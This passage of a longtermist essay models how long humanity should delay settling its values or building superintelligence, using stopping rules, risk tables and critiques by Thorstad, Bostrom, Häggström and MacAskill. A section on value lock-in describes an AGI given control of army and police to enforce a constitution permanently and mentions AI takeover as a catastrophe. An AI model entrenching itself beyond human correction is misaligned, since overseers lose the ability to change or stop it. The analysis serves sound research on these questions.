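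Thorstad finds the usual reasons to expect such a fall too weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would make their decision-makers responsible for at most twenty times as many people, and would increase their incentive to reduce risk by at most the same factor. Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century. These are good replies to Ord and Sagan, but they weaken Shulman's case less, because Thorstad explicitly sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period.

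Thorstad considered the risk Kuznets curve probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but objected to the model Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In that model the hazard rises with the production of consumer goods, but the dangers that worry people most come from knowledge, such as how to build a powerful AI or synthesise a pathogen, and people can have that knowledge without consuming much. Safety research can also create dangers. Thorstad also objected that no ideal planner exists. Each country bears only a fraction of the harm from a global catastrophe and would prefer that others pay to prevent it, so the world spends too little on safety. The later journal version, *High risk, low reward*, keeps both objections.

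Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. They have a point about technology, because each advance in the newer model raises the hazard directly unless policy changes. But they still assume that β is larger than α, so that spending on safety can always outpace the dangers of new technology. This assumption is close to what Thorstad doubts, and if it is false, catastrophe in their model is certain unless consumption falls to zero. The disagreement now depends on that assumption, and neither side has data that would settle it.

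They concede more about the missing planner. They cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that government policy is far from optimal even by conventional standards, and they accept that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result. They add that slowing progress would reduce total risk only if the policy failure were severe and long-lasting. Rivalry between powerful states could easily be such a failure. A reader of the 2019 draft worried that competition between states would change the conclusions, and *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* found that other, equally reasonable assumptions could easily overturn the earlier model's results.

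### Total, selective or no pause

If the hazard depends only on the overall level of technology, the best policy for long-run survival is not to pause. A total freeze could still be safer for a reflection of about a century if the hazard is low today and would peak much higher as technology advances. Jones's model favours a permanent halt, but only because it assumes that a world that stops inventing is perfectly safe. A halt today would not be perfectly safe, because thousands of nuclear warheads already exist.

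A selective pause suits the real world better than pausing everything or nothing. It avoids the one-time risk of developing superintelligence while letting protection against existing dangers improve. On Ord's figures, a world that barred superintelligence and other radical steps, and froze everything else as well, would have a 69% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 2.5% chance of lasting 10,000. If it let vaccines, detection and barriers improve fast enough to halve the pandemic risk every 50 years, those chances would rise to 95% and 72%.

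The halving is an assumption, and it requires someone to separate protective research from dangerous research. Thorstad's example of asteroid defence shows how hard that can be. A reflecting world that expected to last a million years would have good reason to learn how to deflect asteroids. But Ord and others think developing the technology is unwise, because mining companies or armies that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

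## Stopping models: how long is it worth waiting?

A selective pause has to end at some point. People wait because they expect to choose better later, so the best length depends on how fast their judgement improves as well as on how dangerous the wait is. Foresters face a similar problem, which mathematicians call optimal stopping. A growing tree gains timber every year but might burn down before it is felled. The owner should fell it once its yearly percentage growth has dropped to the yearly chance of fire.

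### A rule for when to stop

The same rule works for reflection. Let q(T) be the chance that humanity chooses well after T years of thought, and suppose the hazard rate stays at h throughout. Humanity has to survive the wait and then choose well, so its chance of success is

V(T) = q(T) × exp(−hT)

Another year of thought raises the first factor by the proportion q′(T)/q(T), where q′(T) is the yearly gain, and lowers the second by the proportion h. Waiting pays while the gain is larger, and the best time to stop comes when the two are equal:

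q′(T)/q(T) = h

An invented learning curve shows what this implies. Suppose people who chose today would have a 20% chance of choosing well, and that with unlimited time they would approach 80%. They close the gap with a time constant of 200 years, which means they are 63% of the way there after 200 years and 86% after 400:

q(T) = 0.8 − 0.6 × exp(−T/200)

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has evidence for them. On this curve, judgement at first improves each year by 1.5% of its starting level. If the annual hazard is above 1.5%, it is best not to wait at all.

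| Hazard rate per year | Best wait | Chance of surviving it | Chance of then choosing well | Overall chance of success | Overall chance if the wait is 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 years | 79% | 27% | 21% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 300 years | 74% | 67% | 49% | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | 730 years | 93% | 78% | 73% | 29% |
| 0.001% | 1,190 years | 99% | 80% | 79% | 72% |

If the hazard is 1% a year, waiting raises the chance of success only from 20% to 21%. When the hazard is already low, a tenfold drop adds only a few centuries to the best wait, because little remains to learn by then. The wait doesn't need to be exactly the best length. At 0.1% a year, any wait between 200 and 400 years gives at least a 47% chance of success, but a wait of more than about 1,385 years gives a lower chance than choosing on the first day.

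The best wait is about 210 years using Ord's estimate of total risk, about 0.18% a year, and about 345 years using his estimate without AI, 0.077% a year. Both fit his guess that reflection would take centuries, but only because the curve has a time constant of two centuries.

In this model, the best wait depends on the proportional improvement in the chance of choosing well, so every best wait would be the same if that chance rose from 2% to 8% instead of from 20% to 80%. People who already have a good chance of choosing well gain less from waiting. If they start at 60%, the best wait at an existential risk of 0.1% a year falls from 300 years to 81. The case for a long wait therefore depends heavily on MacAskill's claim that people today are probably making deep moral mistakes. The model also treats a wrong choice as worthless. If a wrong choice were half as good as a right one, the best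 wait at the same risk would fall from 300 years to about 140.

### Slow learning does not justify the longest wait

People who learn more slowly should take longer, but only up to a point. If they learn slowly enough, the added risk from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of what they would learn. In the next table, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year and only the time constant changes.

| Time constant of learning | Best wait | Overall chance of success |
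|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 73 years | 73% |
| 200 years | 300 years | 49% |
| 700 years | 420 years | 31% |
| 2,000 years | 240 years | 21% |
| 3,000 years or more | none | 20% |

With these starting and finishing chances and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait is never much longer than 420 years, however fast or slowly people learn. Halving the hazard doubles this limit. For MacAskill's 10,000 years to be the best length, the hazard would have to be below about 0.004% a year, and people would still have to be making real progress after thousands of years. A different curve would give different limits, but any curve that flattens out makes very long waits hard to justify.

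### How much danger would a decision remove?

The model has so far assumed that all danger ends once humanity commits itself to a set of values. Suppose that a hazard k remains afterwards, and judge success at some distant date D. The chance of surviving until then is

exp(−hT) × exp(−k(D − T)) = exp(−kD) × exp(−(h − k)T)

The first factor on the right does not depend on how long people wait, so the stopping rule is the same as before with h − k in place of h. If the hazard is 0.1% a year during the wait and 0.05% afterwards, the best wait rises from 300 years to about 420. If the hazard falls only to 0.09%, the best wait is 730 years.

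The danger of catastrophe gives humanity a reason to hurry only if settling its values also leads to better protection, for instance by allowing people to build a superintelligence that guards against the other threats. In that case, they also have to count the risk of building it. Agreement on a moral theory would not by itself dismantle any warheads or take a dangerous technique away from anyone who had learned it. If humanity settled its values and changed nothing else, k would equal h, and the danger would give no reason to hurry.

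### A hazard that changes during the wait

When the hazard changes, people should compare each year's gain with that year's hazard. If the hazard starts at Ord's 0.18% and halves every 200 years, the best wait on the illustrative curve rises from about 210 years to about 520. If it halves every 50 years, it shrinks faster than the gains from learning, and stopping never becomes the better choice. By the thousandth year the chance of success is about 70%, and further waiting makes almost no difference. A rising hazard shortens the best wait. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles every century, as it might if the skill to engineer pathogens kept spreading, the best wait drops from 300 years to about 150.

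The year-by-year comparison can mislead people in a crisis. Suppose the hazard is 2% a year for 20 years and then drops to 0.01%. In each crisis year the danger exceeds the gain from learning, so the comparison seems to favour choosing immediately, with a 20% chance of success. People who waited out the crisis and went on reflecting for about 700 years would have a 49% chance. The comparison can mislead in the same way if learning starts slowly, such as when a century passes without progress before a breakthrough. In such cases, people have to compare whole futures, which requires predicting that the crisis will end or the breakthrough will come.

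The best wait is also somewhat longer when the hazard rate is uncertain, because survival is evidence that the rate is low. If the rate is known to be 0.1%, the best wait is 300 years, but if it is equally likely to be 0.2% or nearly zero, the best wait is about 380 years.

### The cost of delay itself

Even if nothing goes wrong, waiting forgoes good lives that humanity could be creating in the meantime. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own and has roughly 10^13 stars. If computers powered by those stars could run simulated human minds, each second's delay in settling them would forgo about 10^29 lives. Even if every person had to be biological, with ten billion living around an average star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

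Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay, because a delay loses so little compared with a catastrophe. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. By that estimate, a one-year delay is about as bad as a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe. Ord's estimate of the loss from each year of delay is lower still, at one part in five billion.

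The stopping rule adds this yearly loss to the hazard, where it makes no visible difference unless the hazard is almost zero. If humanity had eliminated every risk, so that Ord's figure was the only loss from waiting, the best wait on the illustrative curve would still be only about 3,300 years, because by then people would have almost nothing left to learn. A million years would be the best wait only if learning had a time constant of about 95,000 years.

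In a 2026 comment on Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord wrote that reflection would ideally take thousands of years. He added that, by his calculation, humanity had at most millions of years before it began to lose appreciable fractions of the future. That figure is a limit on how long humanity could wait, and gives no reason to expect that reflection would take millions of years.

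These calculations give future people the same weight as present ones. Someone who cares only about people alive today also has to count the deaths that occur during the wait. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, they die at a rate of about 2.5% a year, which is above the 1.5% at which the illustrative curve stops justifying any wait. These deaths count against waiting only if an earlier decision would prevent them. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people with this view would have to balance safety against speed, because people alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

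### Models of when to build superintelligence

Researchers have published several models of this kind, but all of them are about when to build superintelligence, not when to settle humanity's values. In these models, AI becomes safer during the wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a minimal version to Damon Binder, who in 2021 weighed the background risk that accumulates during a delay against the one-off risk of building superintelligence. As in the forester's rule, the best time to build is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe transition equals the background hazard rate.

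If research removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk each year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, then under Binder's condition it is time to build once the transition risk has fallen to about 1%. A government that faced a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, and cared mainly about that, would build sooner, when the transition risk was still about 9%. The more threatened people feel, the sooner they should stop waiting, judged by their own goals.

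McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 might have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research might lower that chance by one percentage point. He put the state risks, such as nuclear war, asteroids and climate change, at about 0.003% a year in total. On these guesses, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. Counting only state risks, he thought humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much danger.

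McAleese did not recommend doing so, because other new technologies carry step risks of their own. Using Ord's estimates, he put these at about 8% for the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first, it might guide humanity safely through the others, but building it first would leave less time to make it safe. He therefore preferred to slow all the risky technologies together. But 8% a century is less than 0.1% a year, under a tenth of the risk reduction he expected from a year of research. By his own guesses, it would be worth waiting the full 50 years for research to remove the risk from AI, after which waiting longer would gain nothing.

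Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends much shorter delays because he considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He supposes that medicine developed with its help could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit drops to 33%.

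When delay is possible, his formula for the best launch time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Take a starting risk of 50%. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is about four years. If it removes a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years. If it removes only one part in a hundred each year, it is best to launch at once. As with moral learning, the longest waits go with an intermediate speed of progress, and most of the delays Bostrom finds are under ten years.

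Most of the difference between these models' results comes from whose survival they count. In the middle case, where the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Replacing the 2.5% death rate with a 0.1% chance of human extinction, and assuming that success ends the danger, lowers the acceptable risk to below 1% and lengthens the best delay from nine years to 38.

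Bostrom also divides the wait into two phases, before and after a system capable of superintelligence exists. He expects safety research to speed up sharply in the second phase, because people can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. This is nearly the reverse of the long reflection, which puts the pause first. Longer lives would weaken the case for speed. If people knew that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most of them could expect to still be alive.

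The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Full speed ahead!* that leaving out future generations also misrepresents people alive today, many of whom care what happens after they die. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, or even a 1% chance, in return for living to 1,000. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that anyone building superintelligence should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom did say that he was examining one moral perspective and leaving the impersonal one for later, and that his results did not support any particular policy. He therefore didn't hide the restriction, but Häggström is right that it largely determines the result. Häggström's point about consent would stand even if the model included future generations, because calculating the best date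 doesn't give anyone the authority to act on it.

Gan instead asks whether a regulator can keep two promises at once. The first is to cap the monthly hazard at about 5% for three companies together. The second is to delay no AI milestone by more than 12 months, since a rival could use a longer delay to catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final model without any protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and can take up to 30 with the permitted delay.

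That leaves enough time only if safety research is about as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, no schedule can satisfy both promises. Gan's own plan, to spend a year on pure safety research before development resumes, requires research to be at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

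The timing of a pause also matters. Pausing for a month is worthwhile if what researchers learn reduces the danger from later development by more than the current model adds during that month. In the scenario, this holds until about month 16 of the 18, when the existing model has become very dangerous and little development remains to be made safer. Pausing at the start is usually best, with the main exception being when stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons become obsolete. If research productivity triples during development and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves to about month nine.

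### From safety research to moral deliberation

Gan's two promises have a close counterpart in a reflection. Suppose people want at least a 70% chance of choosing well and at most a 5% chance of catastrophe. At a hazard of 0.01% a year, they can reflect for about 510 years before the risk of catastrophe reaches 5%. If their chance of choosing well rises from 20% towards 80%, it reaches 70% in that time only if the curve's time constant is below about 290 years. At Ord's non-AI rate of 0.077% a year, they have about 67 years, and the time constant must be below about 37 years. Nobody can promise to meet both requirements without knowing how slow moral learning might be.

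Nobody has measured that speed, and history gives only a rough idea of it. Ord's optimism rests on the moral progress of the past three thousand years, which people made even though few were free to think about such questions. Suppose, for illustration, that this progress tripled humanity's chance of choosing well. Spread over 3,000 years, that is an improvement of 0.037% a year. If nearly all of it came in the last 300 years, the recent rate is 0.37% a year. Ord's non-AI hazard of 0.077% a year lies between the two, so waiting looks like a mistake at the slower rate and clearly worthwhile at the faster one.

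It is also unclear whether the progress would continue. Dai calls it mysterious and hopes that humanity can keep it going by preserving the conditions in which it happened. A commenter on the essay replied that it is not mysterious, because machines made it cheaper to do without slaves and cameras made it more rewarding to look kind. If that explains most of the progress, more centuries of thought would not bring much improvement unless incentives kept changing in the right direction. This explanation seems too dismissive of reformers' arguments, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate the past trend as if reflection alone had caused it.

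Safety research has another advantage over moral philosophy because people can test the result. In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows at first how dangerous the finished system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date in advance. A reflecting world would also do better with a policy like this than with a fixed term of 300 or 10,000 years. But it has no comparable test, because people who had talked themselves into bad values would judge those values to be good.

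The illustrative curve leaves out some ways reflection can go wrong. Dai fears that humanity might drift into a way of thinking it can't escape, or stop early out of collective overconfidence. In the model, a constant yearly chance of such a trap has the same effect as a hazard of extinction. With a physical hazard of 0.01% a year, adding a 0.1% yearly chance of a trap shortens the best wait from 730 years to about 285. Ord expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He may be right about slow ones, but a society would have trouble noticing a trap that changed its standards for recognising mistakes.

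Another reader of Dai's essay raises the more basic problem that people's conclusions may depend on the order in which they hear the arguments. If so, two groups could reflect carefully and still disagree permanently. "Choosing well" would then have no single meaning, so the curve wouldn't be well defined either. The probability of success is easier to define in the safety models, because almost everyone would agree that an AI system that kills everyone has failed.

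The stopping models also assume one large decision. Ord would delay only the radical steps, and denies that he or MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until reflection was complete. Each radical step would then have its own stopping time. This makes a long reflection more tolerable, but people would have to judge correctly, again and again, which steps are irreversible.

Even a society that knew the best time to stop might not act on it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If leaders are never very old or very ill, each new group of them will have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally end such a delay. Bostrom worries most about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing, and a reflection lasting centuries would probably need such an authority.

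## Arguments about settling values too early

An authority powerful enough to delay the choice of humanity's values for centuries could also make that choice too early. If humanity commits to the wrong values and can never change them, it loses whatever a better choice would have brought. How much this risk should count against the dangers of waiting depends on whether values can become permanent, and on how much worse a decent but mistaken future would be than the best one.

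### How values could become permanent

Every past regime has changed or fallen, partly because rulers die, their successors disagree with them, rivals invade and inventions shift the balance of power. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove all of these causes. He builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work that people can.

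Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives the AGI control of the army and the police, whose machines will obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Because AI systems may change as they learn, it also reloads the original from time to time to check the later versions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could bind themselves by treaty in the same way, provided each could verify that the other's machines would comply.

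Rulers might last as long as their laws. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later rulers might not need force, because they could design a population that approves of the regime. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers.

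Space settlement could make values permanent even if no one ruled the world. The distances between stars may make a star system far easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever claims it first could keep it. These claims might also come early, because MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

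Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count a feature of society as locked in once its long-run form becomes much more predictable than before. Society can keep changing after that. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but which country had won could still affect the distant future.

A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The same arithmetic applies to humanity's survival under a falling hazard rate. Suppose a regime has a 90% chance of getting through each stage. If every stage lasts 10 years, it has practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years. If each stage is twice as long as the one before, it has to get through only ten stages to last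 that long, and it has a 35% chance of doing so. If its chance of failure also halves from each stage to the next, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

### Doubts about permanence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson argues that long life has never been enough to keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations outlive their founders, yet their values often change greatly. Software also decays, even though it never dies of old age. Hanson adds that a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine, so MacAskill's argument about value lock-in also depends on one power taking over the world. He thinks only a sudden leap by a single AI could cause this, and he doubts that it will happen. He expects that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

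His examples are weaker against AGI than against earlier rulers, because no firm or city could ever consult an exact copy of its founder. But he is right that stable values and world domination are separate requirements. The scheme also assumes that people can reliably give an AGI the goal they intend. Space settlement avoids the need for domination only if defence is much easier than attack.

Others doubt that the new technologies would all favour stability. A reader of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* thought that the power to redesign oneself and one's descendants would make values change faster. Even *Weak point in “most important century”*, an essay by a proponent of the lock-in hypothesis, calls its author's earlier treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy".

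MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement based on an account of how lock-in could happen, as there is no record of it ever having happened.

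### A narrow target

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a free, rich and peaceful future could still miss most of what was possible. Someone who instead thinks that any such future would be close to ideal can be fairly relaxed about which one humanity commits to. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure a future's value, with extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve at 1. A future exactly as good as a coin toss between those two has a value of 0.5, and they call anything above that "mostly great".

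They ask the reader to imagine a hundred billion happy people who live as they like, without war, environmental destruction or much animal suffering. This world might still depend on digital minds that people own and treat much worse than they should. Its inhabitants might have chosen bliss without friendship or achievement, or achievement with little joy, and philosophers disagree about which would be the mistake. The world might also be tiny compared with what was possible. The people living there might not notice any of these failings.

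In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1, so one low score can ruin an otherwise good future. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value of the future is about 0.03, and the chance of a mostly great future is less than one in a thousand.

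This result depends heavily on treating the factors as independent. A wise society would probably do well on many of them at once, while a foolish one would do badly on many. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would rise to 0.17 and the chance of a mostly great future to 13%. That chance is still low, but it is more than a hundred times higher than if the factors were independent.

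Moorhouse and MacAskill also review the main types of moral theory and find most of them hard to satisfy. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A theory that caps value can also be hard to satisfy if it counts good and bad things separately. If the cap is low enough for one ideal star system to get halfway there, an equally bad star system would do as much harm, so one such system among 10^22 would keep the future from being mostly great. They think the theories that are easier to satisfy are few and have serious problems of their own.

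They acknowledge that their view has an uncomfortable consequence, which is that a 60% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people would reject the theory rather than accept that gamble. Moorhouse adds in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be bleak, since it might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed.

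How much risk a long reflection is worth depends largely on how easy it is to reach a good future. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written with Moorhouse, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5% to 10% of its potential. Suppose, for illustration, that a long reflection could raise that to 50%. Waiting would then be better than not reflecting at all as long as the chance of surviving the wait was above 10% to 20%. At Ord's yearly risk without AI, 0.077%, humanity could wait between about 2,100 and 3,000 years before its chance of survival fell that low. Someone who thinks that a decent future already achieves 80% of the potential, and that reflection could supply all the rest, should accept a risk of at most 20%, which would take about 290 years to build up at the same yearly rate. These are the longest waits that could be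 justified, and the best ones would be shorter.

### A world government that removes a 1% risk

Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that following this rule could do harm. In their example, advanced bioweapons enable small terrorist groups to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

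Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. An action that changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ changes the overall expected value by

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

A world government would affect the value of the future in two ways. It would add value by making us safer, and it would make the surviving future better or worse. Suppose the future without a world government is worth 1, greater safety adds 0.01, and authoritarian control subtracts 0.05. The world government then makes the future worse by 0.04, even though Maxipok implies we should create it. The gain and the loss would cancel if the surviving future lost exactly 1% of its value.

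That result depends on the risk lasting only one century. The table shows the largest permanent loss worth accepting under other assumptions, if nearly all the value at stake lies after the dangerous period.

| What the world government prevents | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|
| A 1% risk of extinction, once | 1% |
| A 1% risk in each of 5 centuries | 4.9% |
| A 1% risk in each of 10 centuries | 9.6% |
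| A 1% risk in each of 100 centuries | 63% |
| A 1% risk, once, if another civilisation would replace ours three times in four | 0.25% |

If nothing else would reduce the risk, the government in the example becomes the better choice after a little more than five centuries. Planners of a 10,000-year reflection would therefore have a strong reason to accept even a quite damaging guarantee of safety, unless they could find a less damaging one.

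The last row comes from MacAskill's guesses about what would follow human extinction. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If the replacements were as good as humanity, preventing extinction would be worth about a quarter as much. That is a large assumption, and MacAskill suspects that most readers think replacements would be worse.

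The comparison also depends on whether the authoritarian control would last. If it had only a one-in-five chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss would fall from 5% to 1%, and the two options would be equally good. Hanson's doubts about lock-in therefore apply to this example too.

### Is the future all or nothing?

Maxipok would still be sound if every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless, because nobody would face a choice that made the future only 5% worse. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons why futures might divide this way. Any society good enough to survive might in time improve until it was close to ideal. Value might have a low ceiling that most surviving societies would reach. Or the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it would have much value.

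They argue against the first that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. They argue against the second that badness has no matching limit, so futures could still range from good to terrible. They are undecided about the third. Even if it is true, different groups may divide the universe between them, and its total value would then depend on the share held by groups that used it well. Small changes in that share could matter a great deal without preventing any existential catastrophe.

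MacAskill's positions are in some tension. The narrower the target for a good future, the closer most futures come to being worthless by comparison, which is nearly the picture that he and Assadi reject. The division of the universe among several powers reconciles these positions. If one power controlled everything, the narrow-target argument would support something quite close to Maxipok, with a bad lock-in counted among the catastrophes.

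A reader of *Against Maxipok*, the short version of the paper, objected online that Bostrom had offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and that a rule of thumb cannot be false. This is fair to Bostrom, but people who treat the rule as their only goal can still make the mistake in the example. A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to improve the distant future reliably. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view, according to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*. By contrast, people know roughly what a safer laboratory or a smaller nuclear arsenal looks like.

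### Who would hold the options

In an interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill gives option value as another reason to prevent extinction over the next few centuries. If humanity survives and later concludes that expanding would be bad, it can choose not to, but nobody can reverse extinction.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects objections from Gloor and several other writers. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that people who would give up settling space for moral reasons would probably settle it fairly well if they went ahead. They expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would handle the choice of whether to settle space worse than people today. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if settlers leave before humanity has finished reflecting, they may end up too far apart to coordinate. One commenter imagined an AI that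 wants to turn the universe into paperclips but first holds a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

The value of waiting depends on who will make the final choice. Suppose two sets of values are equally likely to be right, and that the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing. Choosing today is worth 0.5 on average. If a reflection would reveal the right answer but carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, waiting is worth 0.9, provided good people are certain to be in charge at the end. If bad rulers would ignore the answer and create a worthless future, waiting is better only if the chance of good people being in charge is above 56%. If bad rulers would create a future as bad as the right one is good, that chance has to be above 78%. *Option value*, an introductory guide, points out that an option can have real value and still not justify a delay.

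The objection is strongest against the argument that option value makes preventing extinction the top priority. It is weaker against a long reflection, because the alternative is to choose now, and the people who would choose now may be no better. The calculation above assumed that today's choice would be honest. If a small group is about to lock in its own preferences, delay may improve the chance that somebody better decides. Gloor also notes that even a careful society would still have some dangers to reduce after a long reflection.

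### When keeping options open never ends

An option has no value if nobody ever uses it. But whenever people consider committing to a set of values, someone can object that their successors will know more, and this objection is as strong in year 10,000 as in year 1. In principle, the stopping rule would end the reflection, but a very safe society would feel little pressure from it, and its members might disagree about whether they were still learning.

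If the reflection never stopped, viatopia would become humanity's final state, although MacAskill meant it as an intermediate one. The people living there might not find this tragic, since they would have peace, plenty and good conversation. But on the narrow-target view they would be giving up nearly everything the future could have held, so anyone content with a permanent viatopia is in effect assuming that the target is wide.

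MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties, particularly on space resources and the rights of digital beings, could lapse unless governments approved them again, and that a ban on claiming territory in space could be explicitly temporary. Expiry dates would make people reconsider these commitments at regular intervals, but each generation could renew the ban and put off the decision.

### If people never agree

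Waiting for agreement makes sense only if people would eventually agree, which Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt. They compare today's moral views to people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot in slightly different directions. These people are still close together, but they will be far apart if they walk a hundred miles. Advanced technology would widen the gaps by bringing into conflict moral theories that now mostly agree.

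The problem arises whether or not there are moral truths to find. If there are, they may be so strange that people don't want to act on them, or avoid learning them for fear of being changed. If there aren't, we have no reason to expect people who begin with different intuitions and reflect in different ways to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to choose the best experience from a vast range that no one has ever had.

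Superintelligent advisers would correct factual mistakes, which cause some of today's disagreements. But people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. Greater wealth may not make people much more altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their fortunes could earn.

More reflection could even undo moral progress. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that if today's values are the lucky result of a random process, another thousand years might move people back towards the average. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't generally random, because good arguments have some influence, but he called that influence weak. Good arguments could still achieve a lot over centuries if stronger forces, such as war and economic competition, were held back, but it is uncertain whether a reflecting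 world could do that.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people who continue to disagree. Suppose most people want a comfortable utopia of ordinary human lives, while a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each side would get nearly all it wanted. After considering arguments of this kind, MacAskill raised his estimate of how much of its potential the future will achieve from below 1% to his current 5–10%.

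If trade is the best hope, a reflection only has to last until people understand their own aims well enough to bargain, which could take far less time than finishing ethics. Keeping power widely spread would also matter more, because a dictator doesn't need to trade.

### Wrongs that seem clear already

Many people would say that humanity should permanently rule out slavery and torture while it can, because some questions need no further thought. MacAskill recognises the appeal of this, since leaving values open may seem reckless to someone who fears that a fascist regime will one day take over. But he notes that a fascist who feared liberal democracy could make the same argument.

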